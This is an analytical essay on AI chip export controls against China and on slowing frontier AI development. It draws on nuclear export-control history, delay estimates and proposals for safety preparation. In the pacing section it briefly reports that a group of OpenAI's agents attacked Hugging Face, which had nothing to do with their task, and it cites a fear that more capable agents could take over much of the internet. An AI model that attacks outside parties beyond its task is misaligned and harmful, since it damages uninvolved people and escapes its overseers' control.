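The most expensive known leak involved machine tools. In the early 1980s, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union equipment for shaping submarine propellers. According to the Takshashila Institution's *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), nine machines that cost $17 million made Soviet submarines twenty times quieter and cut the range at which American crews could detect them from about 100 miles to five. The US Defense Department estimated that compensating for this would cost $30 billion. The machines probably weren't the only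 cause, since Soviet submarines had already started to become quieter in the late 1970s.

CoCom also had to keep raising its limits as computers improved. IBM introduced its AT personal computer in 1984, and by 1989 companies outside CoCom were making so many compatible machines that the United States gave up controlling them. The limit on that level of computing power had lasted about five years, although the Soviet Union was still far behind the frontier.

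### Where chips are easier to control

Very few companies can make an AI chip. Belfield (2024) reports in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Pakistan could try another inverter supplier or make its own inverters, but SMIC has no other supplier for the extreme ultraviolet machines that ASML makes, and China cannot yet make a substitute.

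A state also needs far more chips than centrifuge parts. The cafeteria-sized plant Kemp describes could supply a bomb a year, but a large training run takes tens of thousands of chips, so smuggling in a few hundred changes little. The Toshiba case is closer to a leak of chipmaking equipment, because a single machine keeps producing for years.

The nuclear record is less encouraging about enforcement. In 1978 West German officials were confident that their export controls were more than adequate, although Pakistan had already made significant purchases in the country. The United States has had similar trouble with chips that reach China through Southeast Asia, and like West Germany it had a commercial reason not to scrutinize its exports too closely.

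### Where the comparison fails

The amount of fissile material a bomb needs has hardly changed since 1945, while the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year. Enrichment became much easier once, when centrifuges replaced plants that used more electricity than a large city, but Kemp describes the technology needed for a weapon as static since then.

The delay formula shows how much this matters. Suppose controls cut a bomb programme's industrial capacity to a tenth (R = 10) and what remains grows by 10% a year (h = 1.1). Since the requirement is fixed, g is 1 and the delay is

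ln 10 / ln 1.1 ≈ 24 years.

With the same tenfold cut in compute, but g = 10 and h = 2, the delay is nine months. The bomb figures are only illustrative, and a real programme can look for another route, as Pakistan did. But a nuclear control that works can delay a bomb by decades, while an equally severe chip control delays an AI capability by months. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* uses a different method and similarly concludes that export controls and cloud rules provide only a limited delay, because more actors find a capability worth acquiring as costs fall.

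AI models are also easy to copy. China's gift of uranium was enough for two bombs, and Pakistan had to enrich more for every bomb after that. Khan could sell Libya designs and parts, but Libya still had to put them together. A state that downloads or steals a finished AI model can run as many copies as its chips allow. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that AI, as dual-use software, spreads too quickly for a lead to last. Its evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. That is weak evidence of how many months Chinese models lag, but the point about copying does not depend on it.

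Ordinary companies want AI chips far more than they want centrifuges. Few businesses suffered when suppliers withheld enrichment plants, but chip controls cost American companies sales and deny Chinese companies a product they use for online shopping, office software and medical research. CoCom had the same problem with personal computers and eventually relaxed its controls on them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with civilian demand by offering states help with nuclear power if they accepted inspections. Belfield proposes a similar bargain for chips, in which states could import the best ones if they regulated frontier AI and let an international agency check that they were doing so. American controls on China don't include a bargain of this kind.

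China's AI industry also differs from most of the states in Hymans's slow group, which had few scientists and managed them badly. Chinese labs train models that trail the American frontier by months, so the ten extra years shouldn't be carried over to AI. Miller's results suggest that threats do little against a state that has already begun a program and does not depend on the United States for its security. Threats may be more useful for discouraging smaller countries, especially American allies, from starting dangerous AI projects.

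## What is a year of delay worth if nothing is done with it?

Delaying a dangerous capability can prevent a catastrophe if the defences against it are still ready on their original date. If the defences are delayed by as much as the capability, the delay only postpones the catastrophe.

### Postponing a harm or preventing it

Suppose that a capability, once a denied state has it, brings a 2% chance of catastrophe each year until defences are ready. Without controls, the state gets the capability in January 2027. Defences will be ready in January 2032, whatever happens in the meantime. The exposure lasts five years, and the chance of a catastrophe in that time is

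1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%.

If controls delay the capability until January 2028, the exposure lasts four years and the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. The delay removes about a fifth of the risk, even though nobody used the extra year.

Now suppose that defenders start work only when the state gets the capability, and need five years to finish. A year's delay moves their start to January 2028 and their finish to January 2033. The exposure starts a year later, but it still lasts five years and the total risk is still 9.6%.

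The table adds a case in between, in which each month of delay also delays the defences by half a month. It also gives results for shorter delays of four and nine months. Four months is the top of the range estimated for the controls up to mid-2026, and nine months is the delay from a tenfold cut in compute at g = 10 and h = 2.

| When defences are ready | 4-month delay | 9-month delay | 12-month delay |
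|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | 9.0% | 8.2% | 7.8% |
| Half a month later per month of delay | 9.3% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Five years after the capability arrives | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |

Chip controls on China do not slow American labs, which will probably reach a dangerous capability first. If defenders start work when that happens, delaying China doesn't change when they finish, and the first row applies. If they wait for a Chinese model or an attack, the last row applies.

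*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) makes the same distinction for engineered viruses. A philanthropist who speeds up biology might bring new bioweapons forward by a few years. If AI is producing defences at a pace the philanthropist doesn't affect, speeding up biology causes deaths that would otherwise never have happened.

The 2% is only an illustration. Clancy uses a forecasting tournament in which subject experts gave an engineered pathogen a 1.2% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity by 2030, and an 8% chance by 2050. That implies a risk of about 0.4% a year between those dates. The forecasts of people with a good record on short-term questions imply less than 0.1% a year. Both groups had to allow for the chance that nobody would have the capability or that defences would work, so the risk from an available, undefended capability could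 be higher.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) distinguishes state risks, which accumulate for as long as a situation lasts, from step risks, which people run once. Losing control of the first superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human) would be a step risk. If the chance of losing control is 10% and nobody makes the system safer during a year of delay, the chance is still 10% at the end of that year.

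### What an unused year still yields

A year of delay gives people another year of life even if it only postpones the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill 10 million people and the total risk is 9.6%, the expected number of deaths is 960,000, so a one-year delay gains 960,000 years of life. Cutting the risk from 9.6% to 7.8% would save about 185,000 lives on average. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) uses a round figure of 40 remaining years of life for people alive today. At that figure, the lower risk gains 7.4 million years of life, nearly eight times as much as the delay alone.

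The year can also bring better information. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, describe two ways to learn whether a technology is dangerous. People can scale it up and see what happens, which may do irreversible damage, or they can wait, which postpones the benefits. Some side effects appear only after enough time has passed, however widely people use the technology. Going slower therefore keeps open the option of stopping if bad news arrives. But the information is worth nothing to a government that would follow the same policy whatever it learned.

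Some useful progress happens without a plan. Software companies fix flaws and laboratories improve vaccines for their own reasons, so part of the work on defences may continue on a fixed schedule. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the makers of the Firefox browser used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in April 2026 as in an average month of 2025. Attackers also gain as cheap open-weight models improve, so the net benefit is the defenders' gain minus the attackers' gain.

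Governments often care most about the remaining benefit, a temporary military or economic edge over a rival. Unlike the other benefits, it depends on the rival being behind, so it would be worth nothing if controls delayed everyone equally.

### When a one-year lead could be decisive

People who expect a short lead to settle the contest speak of a "decisive strategic advantage". The Lowy Institute traces the term to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defined it as technology sufficient for "complete world domination". A year's lead is most likely to be decisive if AI rapidly improves itself, or if a crisis breaks out before the rival catches up.

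*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that AI self-improvement could lead to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could quickly produce decades of progress in military technology. He compares this to the Gulf War, in which a technological lead of 20 to 30 years helped defeat Iraq, which then had the world's fourth-largest army.

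A one-year lead in AI would become a 20-year lead in weapons only if military research ran 20 times as fast as it does now and factories built the new weapons before the rival caught up. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models are growing 1.9 times as fast as before, which is far below 20 times and concerns AI models rather than weapons. Hacking tools need no factories, so an edge in hacking could appear much sooner than one in aircraft or missiles.

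Sytsma (2026) models the economic version formally in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report. The model simulates two economies, one of which has a temporary head start in AI quality, AI adoption and hardware. After the head start fades, each gap can shrink as the follower imitates the leader, or grow as the leader reinvests its income and learns from use. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with widely varying assumptions. The ranges in the table cover slow and fast investment.

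| Head start | Gaps close over time | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% of runs | 39–46% of runs |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 58–62% |

These shares depend on the model's assumptions and are not probabilities. In 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, a lead in AI quality produced a larger lead, as it would if AI improved itself. Sytsma drew the parameter for this effect uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, where any positive value means self-improvement, so more than 60% of the runs assumed it from the start. Only about 5% of the other runs ended in a hundredfold gap. The model also assumes that AI can replace any worker and that nobody misuses it or loses control of it.

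The model suggests that the length of the lead matters less than whether AI improves itself. Lengthening the lead from three months to twelve raises the share of extreme outcomes by only 7 to 11 percentage points. The lead American labs already have might be nearly enough for dominance if self-improvement is strong, while an extra year rarely leads to dominance without it. Even with self-improvement, the hundredfold gap took about ten years to appear on average, so the lead was not decisive within its first year.

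A crisis could make a lead matter much sooner. Anthropic argues that a government can deploy a new AI capability for finding software flaws, choosing targets or coordinating drones in "weeks, not years". If a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos Preview first, China's government could have used it against American infrastructure before defenders had anything comparable. But if deployment takes weeks, the leader also loses its advantage within weeks of the rival getting the same capability.

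The value of the edge then depends on the chance of a crisis during that period. If a serious confrontation has a 5% chance of starting in any given year, delaying one capability by a single year has a 1 in 20 chance of mattering. A lead that American labs keep renewing would help whenever the crisis came.

The controls might also raise the chance of a crisis over Taiwan. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* (2025) warns that they may reduce China's dependence on Taiwanese chips while the United States remains dependent on them. Chinese leaders might then conclude that a war over Taiwan would hurt the American economy more than their own.

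### How long such leads last

Abiri argues that governments give up safety rules for a lead that will soon disappear. The gap between American and Chinese models narrowed even though American companies attracted almost 12 times as much private AI investment as Chinese companies in 2024. Knowledge spread through published models and researchers who changed jobs. In 2022, 47% of top AI researchers had studied at Chinese universities as undergraduates.

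The gap did not disappear, however. According to Stanford's 2026 report, quoted by Futurism, American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and the best American model was ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. But the release-day lag is only four to eight months, so a government that needs exclusive access to a particular capability for a year cannot rely on the lead to provide it.

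Anthropic thinks that stricter controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which it calls "enormously advantageous". The delay formula suggests that 12 months would be difficult to reach and 24 months very unlikely. At g = 10 and h = 2, stretching a seven-month lag to 12 months requires cutting China's compute by a factor of about 3.5, and reaching 24 months requires a factor of about 70. At g = 3, the factors are about 2 and 13. Better protection against distillation would reduce the cuts needed. Strict enforcement in Rhodium Group's scenarios adds only two to five months at g = 10.

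Anthropic also competes with the labs it wants to restrict. ChinAI, in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, compares the company's position to religious dogma and accuses it of ignoring contrary evidence.

Abiri concedes that a year of superiority could justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits, such as secure infrastructure or a breakthrough in defence. Someone would have to do that work during the year. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* similarly argues that the economic advantage goes to whoever uses models best, because good models quickly become cheap and plentiful. Its evidence includes small Qwen models that run on an iPhone and perform about as well as the best models of a year earlier. An American company that doesn't use a better model during the year gains nothing from China's not having it.

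### Does the value depend on how near superintelligence is?

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argues that the value of delay depends on how close superintelligence is. If it were a few years away and needed the best American chips, delaying China could let American companies reach it first and gain a permanent advantage. If it is not close, controls mainly shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and leave that market to Chinese chips. Brookings saw signs in February 2026 that progress had stalled, and concluded that looser controls were probably right.

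That premise has not held up. The best models' scores have risen faster since 2024 than before, and METR's assessment of Anthropic points to a further acceleration over the past year. By Brookings' reasoning, this strengthens the case for strict controls.

The International Center for Law & Economics distinguishes between a capability that arrives in two or three years and one that arrives in a decade or more. Over the longer period, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the controls stop working. Chinese production is unlikely to replace the denied chips before the 2030s, so controls can still affect a capability that arrives in 2028, but perhaps not one that arrives in 2036.

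Faster progress also shortens the delay, because it raises the catch-up rate, g. But even doubling g shortens the delay only modestly, so the loss is small if each remaining month has become much more valuable.

### What the year costs

A delay postpones benefits as well as harms. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day and argues that a safe superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. Waiting is worthwhile only if it makes the launch safer. In one model that Bostrom cites, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background risk of other disasters, so if safety does not improve during the wait, it is best to launch immediately.

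Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, and says that including future generations can favour very long delays. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. The argument for acceleration also applies mainly to a worldwide delay. If American labs continue at full speed, Chinese patients lose only the benefits they cannot get from abroad.

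Even modest medical benefits from the delayed AI can outweigh the gain in safety. In the earlier example, a year's delay saves 185,000 lives on average if defences arrive on a fixed date. About 11 million people die in China each year, so if the AI would have prevented 1.7% of those deaths, the delay would cause as many deaths as it prevented. If the controls only postpone the catastrophe, much smaller medical benefits would outweigh the gain in safety.

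Clancy reaches a similar conclusion about science as a whole. Leaving aside the risk that civilisation ends, new dangers would have to kill about 0.15% of people each year, or roughly 12 million, to outweigh the benefits of faster science, compared with an expected 200,000 a year in the example. The answer can change if civilisation itself is at risk. In one version of the model, using the experts' forecasts, slower science is better if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. Clancy also considers the possibility that it is already too late to stop the danger, in which case slowing science would lose benefits without reducing the risk. The same applies to chip controls once someone has published a model with the capability.

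Retaliation is harder to quantify. China announced a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, the day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory. It suspended the ban for a year in November 2025, but has extended the suspension by only two months, until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). A ban on exports for American military use remains in force. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports a similar extension for rare earths. Beijing can therefore respond to the November rule on rented chips by letting both suspensions expire. Not all of this retaliation can be attributed to chip controls, since the first rare-earth restrictions, in April 2025, followed new American tariffs.

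American companies also lose sales. According to Betz (2026), *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter and then stopped shipping them. That was about 2% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres. If China still provided 20–25% of the company's total revenue, as it did before the controls, it would be buying another $26–35 billion of products each quarter. The real loss is much smaller, because chips are scarce and other customers buy many of those that China cannot. American rules are also not responsible for all of it, since the shipments stopped even though Washington had approved them. Abiri cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no sign of harm to innovation, as the affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents.

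The loss of influence may last longer. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that Washington's frequent policy changes make it hard for the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan to plan their industries. These changes also give friendly governments a reason to build AI systems that do not depend on the United States. Chinese companies offer such governments a cheap alternative, with models that Asia Society puts at about a tenth of the cost of American ones with similar scores.

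Controls may also make cooperation on safety harder. Abiri argues that governments that see AI as a race avoid binding limits because they fear the limits will restrain them more than their rival. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, which the United States and China attended, the only firm commitment was to meet again. Anthropic expects the opposite, arguing that a close race pushes companies to release models before testing them properly, and that talks with China go best when the United States is far ahead.

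American labs have been ahead throughout, but a lead of several months has not been enough to bring about a binding agreement with China. A longer lead would give the labs more room to slow down for safety work. If they don't use that room, the controls still strain US diplomatic relations.

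## What would have to be done in the time, and how long does it take?

Defenders have more time than the delay chip controls add. They can start when a capability appears at an American lab, and have until a rival or an attacker gets it. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average. If chip controls caused one to four of those months, defenders would have had three to six months without controls.

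### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She considers using this time to prepare more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the capability from spreading.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes preparation as adaptation, which means reducing the harm that a capability does once it has spread to a given extent. Against hacking, for example, police can deter attackers, software companies can fix flaws before anyone exploits them, and hospitals can keep backups so that a successful attack does less damage. Most policies instead try to influence which AI systems exist and who has them, which becomes harder as more developers can build them and also blocks useful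 applications.

The buffer is now about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models take to match the scores of closed models. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. If Chinese labs stopped publishing their models, the buffer would grow to about six months, because attackers could still wait for an American model like Ergo. Chip controls on China can add at most about three months to the buffer, unless American companies also stop publishing strong models.

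### How long preparations take

Installing a patch for a known flaw can take days. In November 2021 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave federal agencies two weeks to fix newly discovered flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Other organisations are often much slower. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017 for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack, but two months later the attack still infected more than 200,000 computers. After a serious flaw was found in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, a US government review board predicted in 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer. AI has made it much faster to find flaws and write patches, but each system's owner still has to install the patches.

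Replacing a whole class of software takes far longer. In 2016, the US standards agency NIST began looking for encryption that quantum computers could not break, and it published the first standards in 2024. In 2022, the government set a target of finishing the switch by 2035.

Researchers can develop a vaccine within a year if the groundwork exists. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine less than 11 months later. Researchers had already spent years working on related coronaviruses and the mRNA method. Production and distribution took longer, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Factories, laboratories and early-warning systems take more time and money to build. A White House plan of September 2021 for vaccines, tests and disease surveillance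 allowed seven to ten years and $65 billion.

Companies have taken well over a year to protect their model weights even against ordinary criminals. Anthropic published its requirements for this level of security in September 2023 and put them into effect 20 months later, in May 2025, although it may not have needed all that time. These measures were not meant to stop the most capable states. Parrack (2026) says in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that leading labs are not on track to withstand a state attacker and would probably need outside help.

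Arms agreements vary most in how long they take. The United States and Russia negotiated New START, which limits long-range nuclear weapons, in about a year, but they could build on the inspection rules of an earlier treaty, START I, which had taken nine years. The treaty that banned the superpowers' medium-range missiles took six years, including a break of more than a year after the Soviet Union walked out.

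The last column of the table shows how far ahead of a capability's first appearance each preparation would have to start if a rival gets the capability seven months after that appearance.

| Preparation | Time it takes | Head start needed |
|---|---|---|
| Installing an urgent patch | 2 weeks | None |
| A new vaccine, up to first approval | 11 months | 4 months |
| Protecting weights against criminals | 20 months | 20 months |
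| An arms agreement | 1 to 9 years | 5 months to over 8 years |
| Vaccine factories and disease surveillance | 7 to 10 years | 6 to 9 years |
| Replacing encryption | 19 years | 18 years |

Weight security takes 20 months, and all of that work has to be finished before the model exists, because a thief can take the model as soon as it does. The lag gives defenders no extra time for this work, since a theft would end the lag.

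If chip controls did not add four months of delay, the rival would follow after three months, and every preparation except patching would have to start four months earlier. Four months is more than a third of the time needed for a vaccine, but only about a twentieth of a seven-year plan. Chip controls therefore help most with work that takes about as long as the rival's lag. They make little difference to the slowest preparations, which governments have to start years before they know exactly which capability is coming.

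### Slowing the frontier

Defenders would also have more time if the leading labs reached dangerous capabilities later. Pacing aims to achieve this by slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

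In September, Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea of slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, an AI company that had nothing to do with their task. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet.

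Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic has committed to doing regardless of what others do. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei does not want to stop training models, but he thinks that an extra "year or two" before they reach critical capabilities, spent on alignment (making models reliably act as intended), could greatly reduce the risk.

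In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve weight security and alignment. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

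Some outsiders propose much larger steps. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies wait perhaps nine months before using a model for AI research, about 20 times as long as Anthropic's wait. Another option in the paper would require companies to spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety work that they publish, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. A company that previously used 30% for this would have to cut it to a sixth. With the exponents from Tadepalli's model and the same research staff, it would then find better algorithms about 2.2 times more slowly.

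Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want labs to agree on limits on capability itself and to put safeguards in place before each step up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A lab would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

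Loss is easy to compare between labs, but Kaplan objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would not have distinguished OpenAI's GPT-4o from its far more capable o3. It would also encourage labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which it would not restrict.

Some critics don't trust the companies to restrain themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition pushes companies to take risks, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Outside evaluation is also limited, because Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence to avoid helping other developers. Secrecy that protects a company's lead makes it harder for the public to check whether that company is slowing down.

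### Spending the lead

American labs can slow down without falling behind only if Chinese labs slow down too, or if the Americans have a lead to spend. Suppose the lead is worth L months of progress at the American labs' current pace. They slow to a fraction s of that pace, while Chinese labs advance at a fraction c of it. The lead runs out after

T = L / (c − s)

months, provided that c is greater than s. By then, American labs are (1 − s) × T months behind their original schedule, and this is the extra time they have gained for safety work. The table uses a lead of seven months.

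| Chinese pace (c) | American labs stop (s = 0) | American labs go at half speed (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lead gone in 7 months, 7 gained | Lead gone in 14 months, 7 gained |
| 0.75 | Lead gone in 9 months, 9 gained | Lead gone in 28 months, 14 gained |
| 0.5 | Lead gone in 14 months, 14 gained | Lead never runs out |

If China continues at full speed, a seven-month lead gives American labs seven extra months for safety work, whether they stop completely or slow to half speed. If they use four of those months, only three remain for a military or economic advantage, so a government can't count all seven both as time for safety and as an advantage over China.

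Amodei says that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, but that depends on how much Chinese progress slows. At half speed, American labs would need two years to gain the first of his extra years. For a seven-month lead to last that long, Chinese progress would have to slow by about a fifth. To gain two extra years, it would have to slow by about a third. In both cases the lead would be gone at the end, and China would have to slow by half for the lead to stay intact. Amodei therefore combines pacing with stricter chip controls. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access.

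If China's progress depends on American progress, China might slow down when American labs do, without being forced to. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, December 2026) argues that the useful question is how the gap would change if American labs slowed down. It divides Chinese capabilities into those that China produces with its own compute, talent and data, and those it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, purchased training environments and the use of American models. Two countries could both trail by seven months, but if American labs slowed down, the one that depended on copying them would soon have less left to copy.

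Lifland and colleagues expect this effect to make pacing useful even without a deal with China, because Chinese labs would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. But smuggled chips would remain just as useful when American labs slow down, and Chinese labs could keep learning from existing models until they caught up. In Gan's model, a follower that at first gets most of its progress from the leader still closes a six-month gap a year after the leader stops. By that model's illustrative figures, then, even heavy Chinese dependence on American labs would at most double the value of the lead.

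Parrack thinks the United States can pace without falling behind because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that this advantage matters more than a lead of a few months. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, enough for research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. In principle, the American lab could move about 70% of its research compute to safety and security and still match the Chinese lab's speed. Pacing might lose little time overall, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

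The nine-to-one ratio is at the top of the range that ChinaTalk's count implies. If American labs were progressing 1.9 times as fast as Chinese labs, the lag should have grown quickly, but it hardly changed between January 2025 and July 2026. Chinese labs have probably made up the difference by copying, so Parrack's argument works only if American companies protect their models and methods much better than they have so far. Parrack accepts that the lead is unreliable without better security and wants to use pacing to gain time to improve it.

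A lead can also shrink before anyone uses it. Anthropic (2025) told Congress that DeepSeek's R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to six. Epoch AI's scores give different figures, but a lab that had planned a year-long slowdown based on the 18-month figure would have had to abandon it halfway. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, nevertheless argues that people who expect pacing to let China win misjudge what China can do.

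An agreement with China would remove most of this problem, but chip controls make one harder to design. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Amodei wants to negotiate while keeping the controls, so China would have to accept limits on its AI without getting the chips. Washington could instead offer to relax the controls in return for limits it can verify. But if China later broke the deal, it would keep the chips already delivered, and Washington would lose the delay from the controls.

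### What happened to the time since October 2022

Four years and two months have passed since the first country-wide controls. The delay caused by the controls is only a small part of that time, but the whole period shows how well governments and companies use time when they have it.

They did build some useful institutions. Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the United States created the body that became CAISI. The European Union and California passed laws that require the largest developers to assess or disclose serious risks. Anthropic strengthened its weight security and has begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei notes that in September 2026 the White House agreed with China to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is a start, but it doesn't limit what either country can build.

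The slow preparations went worse. Congress never provided most of the money for the 2021 pandemic plan, and in August 2025 the US health department cancelled about $500 million of mRNA vaccine projects. CISA lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. The AI-driven attacks that Britain's cyber agency described in November 2026 succeeded mostly because organisations had still not taken ordinary precautions.

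Anthropic has criticized both the controls and the lack of other measures. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to maintain the American lead. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) said that transparency laws and chip controls were not enough, and compared political institutions to a creature that takes a day to say hello. Both men work for a company that benefits from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, but the record on pandemic funding and computer security does not depend on their claims.

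Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers. This partly excuses the delay in alignment research, but not the delay in building vaccine factories, replacing insecure software or protecting weights, none of which required a more capable model. A five-year programme that began in October 2022 would now have ten months left.
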